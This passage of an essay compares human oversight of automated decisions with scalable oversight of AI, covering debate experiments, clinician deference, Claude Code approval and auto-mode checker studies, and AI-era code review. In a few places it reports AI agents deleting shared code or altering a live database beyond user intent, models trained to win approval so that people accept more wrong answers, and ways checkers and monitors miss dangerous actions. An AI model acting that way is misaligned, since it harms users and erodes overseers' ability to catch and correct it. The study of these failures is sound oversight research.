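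The judges' difficulties also differ in kind. Most participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study didn't know Lojban, but they could look up a word online and understand the definition. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard only because they contain specialist facts, and that they don't require long chains of reasoning. Results about people who lack facts may not apply to someone who has every definition in a proof from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics but still can't follow the argument.

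Expert answers also become a poor measure of a judge's accuracy as models approach or surpass the experts. Suppose experts answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. A judge who is always right will agree with them only 90% of the time, while a judge who makes exactly the same mistakes will agree every time, so an experimenter who had only the experts' answers would choose the less accurate judge.

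Before they reach that point, researchers can still test whether a method keeps its advantage as they make the questions harder and widen the gap between judge and model. Recchia and colleagues particularly recommend testing harder questions, because a stronger judge may do well on easy ones just by knowing the answers. If a method's advantage shrinks at each step, it is unlikely to recover later. A steady advantage is more promising, but the trend could still change when even the experts can no longer follow the work.

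Zhang and colleagues take a mathematical approach that doesn't need an expert's answer. A person accepts a model's claim only after it passes a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, a quick random test catches a wrong answer to a large matrix multiplication at least half the time. A wrong answer survives five such tests at most once in 32 attempts ($1/2^5$), however cleverly the model argues for it. The checker's mistakes weaken this guarantee. Zhang and colleagues include a term for these mistakes, but they ran their simulations only with models, so they did not measure how often people make them.

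That guarantee holds only for tasks where somebody can calculate in advance how likely the checks are to catch an error. Few tasks outside mathematics and computing meet this condition. If a model proposes a ten-year research programme, a reviewer can check its citations and budget, but nobody knows how likely those checks are to expose a bad plan.

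## When overruling a machine helps, and what improves it

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study corrected some of the model's mistakes but still scored lower than the model, because they also changed right answers to wrong ones. A caseworker reviewing automated benefits flags can likewise correct some flags and wrongly overrule others. In both settings, overruling the machine helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

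### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $q$. An overseer sees each answer and can reverse it. She reverses wrong answers at rate $w$ and right answers at rate $r$. The final answer is right if the machine was right and she left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she reversed it:

$$\text{accuracy} = q(1 - r) + (1 - q)w$$

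The machine's accuracy alone is $q$, so she improves on it only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

If a machine is right 75% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she reverses wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which she reverses right ones. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer who catches half of that machine's mistakes will lower its accuracy if she reverses more than about one in 200 of its right answers.

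This calculation is an illustration for this comparison, not a finding from either field. But Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a theorem that contains the same condition in other notation. They add a second condition for outperforming the unaided person: the machine's advice must correct more of her errors than it causes. This second condition matters most where the law or good sense rules out leaving the decision to the machine.

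In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the model got 192 questions wrong and people corrected 72 of them, so $w = 0.375$. Their overall accuracy of 0.71 implies that $r$ was about 0.18, meaning they spoiled more than one in six of the model's right answers. The ratio $w/r$ was about 2.1, and they needed 3 to match the model's accuracy. With the same number of corrections, they would have matched it if they had spoiled one right answer in eight.

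These rates are only approximate. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so people who agreed with it weren't overruling it. Excluding those cases lowers $w$ to about 0.30 and the ratio to about 1.7. But the model may also have switched from right answers to wrong ones in other conversations, in which case people overruled fewer right answers than $r$ implies.

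### Seven groups of clinicians

Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the AI systems were simulated. The published counts are detailed enough to work out both rates:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | $w$ | $r$ | $w/r$ | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
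| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
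| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

Clinicians improved on the AI in only three studies, and in all three they had been more accurate than the AI before they saw its answers. Catching many of the AI's mistakes was not enough to improve on it. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 42% for endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also rejected a fifth of the AI's right answers, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

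Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. The counts also support a different explanation, that clinicians stuck with their own wrong first diagnoses. In all four studies, most of the correct AI answers they rejected contradicted such a diagnosis. On knee scans, this was true of 238 of the 249 correct answers rejected. These clinicians lost more by ignoring correct advice than they could have gained by being more suspicious of the AI.

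### What an appeal changes

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. A reviewer who rechecked all of them would need a ratio of more than 19 to do any good ($9{,}500/500$). If claimants appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones, a reviewer who rechecks only the appeals sees 580 cases, of which 200 are wrong. The ratio she needs then falls to 1.9 ($380/200$).

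Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and claimants appeal 200 of the wrong decisions and 380 of the right ones. A reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong decisions she sees and 20% of the right ones, a ratio of 3. If she reviewed all 10,000, she would correct 300 and spoil 1,900. If she reviews only the appeals, she corrects 120 and spoils 76, but never sees the other 300 wrong decisions. Reviewing only appeals does more good than harm because claimants know their own circumstances and are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong, even before counting any evidence they bring.

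The benefit depends on people appealing wrong decisions more often than right ones. If they appealed both at the same rate, the reviewer would still need a ratio of 19. A critic model could play the claimant's part for someone judging a stronger model, but only if it objected to wrong answers more often than to right ones. In Google DeepMind's debate training, the critic learned to attack correct solutions too, so the judge could learn little from the fact that it objected.

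### Unequal costs

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. If reversing a right answer costs $C_r$ and leaving a wrong one in place costs $C_w$, overruling helps only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{q}{1 - q} \times \frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

Suppose a model's proofs are right 99% of the time. If building on a false proof did as much harm as setting a true one aside, a checker's rejections would help on balance only if she were more than 99 times as likely to reject a false proof as a true one. If building on a false proof does 50 times as much harm, she needs to be only about twice as likely. So a fallible checker can be worth having even when the model is much more accurate than she is.

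Whether overruling helps also depends on whose costs count. In the benefits office, a caseworker who rejects a correct flag costs the office £1,900, and one who confirms a false flag costs a claimant £1,900. An office that considered only its own money would ignore the second mistake and never want her to reject a flag. If the two costs count equally, she would improve accuracy even by tossing a coin over each flag, because the software described earlier is right about only 30% of them (the threshold is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$, and a coin gives a ratio of 1).

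### When people and AI together beat both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.23$). Recchia and colleagues point out that this loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

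The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two ($g = 0.46$), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments compared different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points above the AI's own score, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is 4 points below the AI's own score. Recchia and colleagues' first study had almost the same results as the hotel review experiment.

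Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the split arises because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who ignores the AI completely will match the better of the two if she outperforms the AI, and will fall short if the AI outperforms her.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, drawing on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$, or $-0.20$ without eight outlying experiments), so more capable AI has not removed the problem.

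AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and its authors audited only 30 papers at each stage. A model from another developer rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the figures from up to about a tenth of all the papers could still contain errors.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The benefits office could divide its work this way, with software looking for duplicate wage entries and the caseworker ringing the employer. But the evidence is thin, because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and the comparison in the 2026 analysis was exploratory.

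### Thinking before seeing the advice

A remedy for deference should raise $w$ by more than it raises $r$, allowing for how often the machine is right. Few experiments report both rates, but some report both overall accuracy and accuracy when the machine was wrong. One of these, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), tested cognitive forcing, the use of designs that make people think before they accept advice.

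| Remedy | Comparison | When the machine was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% → 27% correct | 56% → 57%, not significant |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues, first study) | Conversation with the model only | More correct answers ($p < 0.001$) | 69% → 73%, not significant |
| Suggestions for checking the answer (Recchia and colleagues, second study) | The model's answer and a web search | No significant difference | 74% → 73%, not significant |

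Buçinca and colleagues analysed responses from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table pools all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the gain can't be credited specifically to answering first.

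On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the ingredient 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people also rejected correct suggestions more often, about 33% of the time instead of 28%. With or without forcing, they did much worse than the AI alone.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested more directly whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing the AI's support. People recruited in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with AI support that was sometimes wrong. Wrong support harmed their judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves. Because the experiment focused on the AI's errors, it provides little evidence about the drawbacks of judging first when the AI is right. The clinicians in Campagner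 and colleagues' seven studies all judged first, and many of them then kept a wrong diagnosis.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

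### Explanations that people can check

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche found some studies in which showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer, and others in which it only added to their workload. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference in their 2024 analysis. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the gains were measured against people working alone, and the difference may be due to other features of those experiments.

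Differences in how much effort checking takes probably explain some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check by following the line, but a list of the factors behind a risk score may leave the caseworker with as much work as before.

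An explanation that people can't check may only make the answer more convincing. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded right. *Who Does What?* cites another in which explanations made users overestimate how accurate a model's answers were.

Arguments for both answers avoid this one-sidedness. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave to its original answer by about 5 on average, but only by about 3 if they had first read a case for each side. Reading both cases made people more cautious about the model in general, and the researchers found no significant sign that it made them better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their stated probabilities were less accurate on average than those of people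 who had not read the arguments, because the model was usually right and the extra confidence was warranted. In a Google DeepMind study with weak models as judges, debate similarly helped when the overseen model was wrong and hurt when it was right, and neither effect was consistently larger.

### Money, training and more reviewers

Bonuses have had little effect on accuracy so far. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy. In the second, people who could earn $15 for each correct answer scored about the same as those who couldn't, although their instructions also differed. Bonuses should help when people could find the mistake but aren't trying, and these participants may have been unable to find it.

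The same limit applies to training. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial about questioning the model and still did worse than the model. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to check answers as their two most accurate participants did, using 72 records of those participants' web research, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a more successful training programme, from research on human advice, that reduced biases and led people to take more advice. Taking more advice lowers $r$, but it also lowers $w$ unless people learn which advice to reject.

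Adding reviewers can improve accuracy even if each would lower it alone. Suppose three people with the rates from Recchia and colleagues' first study review each answer independently, and overrule the model only if at least two want to. They would reverse about 32% of its wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. The ratio of these rates would be 3.8, up from 2.1 for a single reviewer, and accuracy would be about 77%, compared with 75% for the model alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a question that misleads one person tends to mislead others.

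The voting rule also affects how well review works. Under the AI Act's rule for biometric identification, either of two checkers can block a match. If each checker rejects 80% of false matches and 10% of true ones, independently of the other, the pair rejects 96% of false matches and 19% of true ones. The pair catches more mistakes, but the ratio of false-match to true-match rejection rates drops from 8 to about 5. Losing more true matches is worthwhile if a false match could get an innocent person jailed.

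Repeated checks by one person involve the same trade-off, as Zhang and colleagues show, because each further check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a model's claims are true 75% of the time, and each check exposes a false claim half the time but wrongly fails a true one 5% of the time. If the checker rejects any claim that fails a check, she will be right about 84% of the time with one check, 86% with two and 82% with five. Splitting a long argument among many judges has its own problems. In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step, verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

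### Overseers without independent knowledge

Judging first is useful only if the first judgment is informative. The clinicians were right between 59% and 83% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, so a disagreement was some evidence that the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time on two-option questions, so when the model disagreed with them, they had little reason to think it was wrong. Results about judging first from radiologists or benefits staff therefore may not apply to people who judge models on subjects they don't know.

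An overseer who is much less accurate than the machine overall can still be useful if she has information the machine lacks. Suppose software is right about 90% of claims. For 5% of claims, a caseworker can find the right answer by phoning the employer, and the software is right about only half of those. If she makes those calls and overrules the software only when they show it is wrong, she corrects a quarter of its mistakes and adds none, so accuracy rises to 92.5%. The child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County had this kind of extra information because they had heard the calls. A non-specialist reviewing an unfamiliar proof usually has no such advantage, unless someone gives her a check that is easier than the proof itself.

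The findings about independent votes and checks that take little effort should therefore carry over to scalable oversight better than those about judging first. Even so, the model must not be able to pass these checks just by being persuasive.

Training a model to win approval can stop an overseer from being useful without making the model less accurate. In Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about passages. Suppose a model was right 75% of the time, and people reversed 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, a ratio of 4. If training cut the 60% to 36% and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall to 2.4, and people's reversals would go from improving the results to making them worse, which a developer who tracked only the model's accuracy would not see.

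## Cases where both problems occur together

Programmers who use AI agents face both problems. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending data to other services. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agents partly by the fact that people check them much less often than they act. The programmer may not understand a command the agent proposes, and the command could harm a customer by deleting their records.

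### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Most of the 15 agent products compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also ask about each command or call, so a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the approval rate may not have risen.

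An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the user refuses 30. Her approval rate is 97% whether she refused all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, or 30 harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Users therefore don't approve everything, but a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of whether she would spot a dangerous command.

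The rate also excludes actions users have chosen not to be asked about. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all requests.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

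Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for the testers to catch too, so having a person approve whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point.

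Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the experiment has several weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Anthropic didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the refusals did more good than harm. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

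Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, which would move users from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

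That may be a sensible change, but the figures don't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more to begin with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

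More attention wouldn't help with every request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, this user has the power to stop the action but lacks epistemic access.

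*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests previewing an action's effects, asking for approval only when an action is risky, and providing a way to undo the rest. It presents the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test. An undo option, like an appeal, helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. In Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents, one agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Colleagues would soon notice the missing code, but a customer whose record an agent altered might not find out for months and would have no decision letter to appeal against.

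### More code than people can review

A programmer who approves an agent's actions still has to check the code it writes, and in many companies a colleague has to check it too. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked this second check at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

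The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

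Total volume grew 3.1 times because the number of active developers also rose, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

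| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

So people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, so at least half of those 99 had some machine review.

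It is less clear whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may have caught very little in many of the changes they approved. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, because these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so its figures probably aren't typical.

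Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review relative to the amount of code in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on other changes. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures come from somewhat different sets of changes. The pattern resembles what He and colleagues found at their company, where the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

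### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and they propose comprehension audits to test whether teams understand such work. They designed the audits for companies developing the most capable AI systems, where flaws in research code could affect the next model. An auditor would choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as very little human review. The auditor would study the code and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody could cram.

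The meeting would resemble the oral examination for a doctoral thesis and might last 90 minutes. Team members could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them would have to answer adequately on each important aspect of the work. They would need to understand the design, the code and the process they followed thoroughly, and to know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

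A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. The team could appeal to a review board, and the company could not punish individuals for a poor result. Bodkin and colleagues include the rule against punishment partly to keep engineers from becoming the scapegoats that Elish described.

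Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f = 25\%$, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. With $f = 5\%$, the same 17 audits would find one only 58% of the time, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. Small samples can therefore reveal that people across a company no longer understand its work, but they can easily miss the problem if it is confined to a single team.

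A comprehension audit would measure what a team understands about a design, but not whether the design is sound or how many errors the team's reviews catch. It would still test whether people actually understand the system, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that a system's design enable overseers to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check AI output more carefully if they might have to explain it, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking and showed less automation bias. No company has yet tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature.

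### Rulings that a language model drafts

Unlike engineers, who can choose their tools, people whose benefits or legal rights depend on a document that a language model drafted usually have no such choice. In 2024, Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google model in appeals over unemployment benefits. Todd Feathers reported for Gizmodo that the model would analyse the transcript of each hearing and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review before issuing. The department hoped to cut the time a ruling took from hours to minutes.

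Suppose the draft states that a claimant admitted resigning, when in fact she said that her employer had dismissed her. A referee who compared the draft with the transcript would find the mistake, but careful comparison takes up much of the time the model is supposed to save. Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, worried that the savings depended on a cursory review. The claimant is well placed to notice the mistake because she knows what she said, but she might not be able to get it corrected. One of the lawyers, Elizabeth Carmona, warned that a court reviewing the case could not substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. A false statement of fact might therefore be harder to overturn in court than a legal error.

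Gizmodo described a plan, but a documented mistake occurred in a federal court in Mississippi. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not part of the case, misquoted the law and relied on declarations that were not in the court's record. Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors within days, and he replaced the order. He later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and that the draft had gone onto the court's docket before the usual checks.

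Anyone who compared the order with the court's own file could have found these errors. The judge knew far more law than that comparison required, so his difficulty was different from that of a mathematician who can't follow a proof. The state could contest the order easily because it had lawyers who knew the file and a judge who was still handling the case. A claimant representing herself might notice a false statement about her job but would be much less likely to notice an invented precedent.

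A drafted ruling is easier to contest than a risk score in one respect, because it makes factual statements that the claimant can check. The cleaner could compare a statement such as "the claimant earned £1,900 in March" with her payslips. The draft's reasons may not be what led the model to its recommendation, but she can still disprove any that are false. If the office required every factual statement in a draft to cite a line in the file, she and the reviewer could check each one without searching the whole file, though they would still have to look for anything the draft had left out.

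### When the reviewer is also a machine

Companies increasingly have one AI system review another because human attention is scarce. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models reviewing code defer to a tool as people do. The tool was a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and notes which safety checks are present. They took 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a version with a security flaw and the repaired version, and asked models whether each function was safe. They collected 16,572 verdicts across eleven model configurations.

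Some of the tool's notes were deliberately false. They were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that a check added by the repair was missing. The model had the code, so it could have verified either claim.

Models were much more likely to verify the alarms than the assurances. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes made almost no difference to accuracy.

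Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction improved results on the first set of functions but not on new ones. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. All this evidence comes from short pieces of C and C++ code that the models saw in isolation, so the effect may differ for other kinds of review.

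The checker in Claude Code's auto mode sometimes makes a similar mistake. In tests on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the checker so that they can't persuade it to approve an action, but a vague instruction from the user can still mislead it as a false assurance would.

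If models reviewing benefits decisions behaved as Liu and Gao's did, a note reading "wages verified" might stop the model from looking for the duplicate entry in the cleaner's file. Her complaint that her employer had reported one month twice would probably lead the model to look for the duplicate and find it. Nobody seems to have tested this on benefits files, but if it holds there, replacing human reviewers with models would make it more important for claimants to be able to say what went wrong.

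Review by a second model alone would not satisfy the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the 2017 guidelines, the reviewer should be a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation could still use a model to search the file for possible errors, provided a person then examined them, considered the claimant's side and made the decision.

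This rule might protect claimants badly if models are better reviewers, but Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence that they are better at handling claimants' challenges. The model caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers, who faced a stream of mostly harmless requests with no one to tell them which to worry about. A person handling a challenge has a specific objection to investigate and someone to ask about it. The law also doesn't prevent an office from using a model to check every decision before it goes out, when no claimant has yet objected and a human reviewer would have thousands of files to read.

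False alarms from the two kinds of check also have different consequences. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about four harmless actions for each dangerous one it stopped. This does little harm when the agent can usually find another way to do the task. In a benefits office, a checker that held back four correct payments for each wrong one would leave four people short of money, and each would need someone with the authority to release their payment.

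## Is it one research problem?

Programmers who supervise AI agents face both fields' problems in one job, but that doesn't make the two problems the same. People have argued since at least 2016 that the fields have common ground. The early arguments were about which AI risks deserve attention, and the claim about oversight came later.

### From common ground to a common problem

Baum (2016) wrote in an opinion article that short-term and long-term AI issues are "not so distinct" and that people could work on both at once. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a dispute between "presentists", who want attention to go to near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that may come later. He proposed that everyone who cares about AI's effects on society join forces to support technical research and policy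 that would help in both the near and long term, and to persuade more AI researchers to care about those effects.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and collaborations developed now could shape what happens much later, and that researchers working on current problems could use forecasts from those who study long-term ones.

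Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up how advanced a system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. For example, a system already in use could cause inequality that lasts for generations. The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI arriving soon.

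*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that scholars with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected AI policies while keeping their different views. It borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

Prunkl and Whittlestone don't discuss human oversight, and it doesn't appear in the abstracts of the other three papers. Their arguments are about whether people with different worries should cooperate, and people can cooperate without working on the same research problem.

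*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) makes the more specific claim that accountability research and scalable oversight "both grapple with reliable human supervision of complex systems". The paper makes this claim in half a sentence and doesn't develop it. The claim also fits poorly with the paper's description of accountability research as a search for who is legally and institutionally responsible when AI causes harm. For example, a government could identify the manager responsible for every false debt and still supervise its software very badly.

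### The argument in steps

Roytburg and Miller's remark suggests an argument that they don't spell out:

1. Both fields rely on a person to check a machine.
2. That person fails for the same reasons in both.
3. So one body of research can serve both.

Both fields have relied on a person, the caseworker in one and the rater in the other, but both have begun to move away from that arrangement. Green proposes that the public or an elected body approve an algorithm before anyone uses it, and alignment researchers increasingly use models as judges. In both approaches, people make the rules and check the results, while someone or something else handles individual cases.

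The claim that people fail for the same reasons in both settings is partly true. Caseworkers and people who judge models both run short of time, and in experiments both have accepted wrong answers they had the means to question. But a caseworker could often settle a question by phoning an employer, while a non-specialist may be unable to follow a proof even with every page of it.
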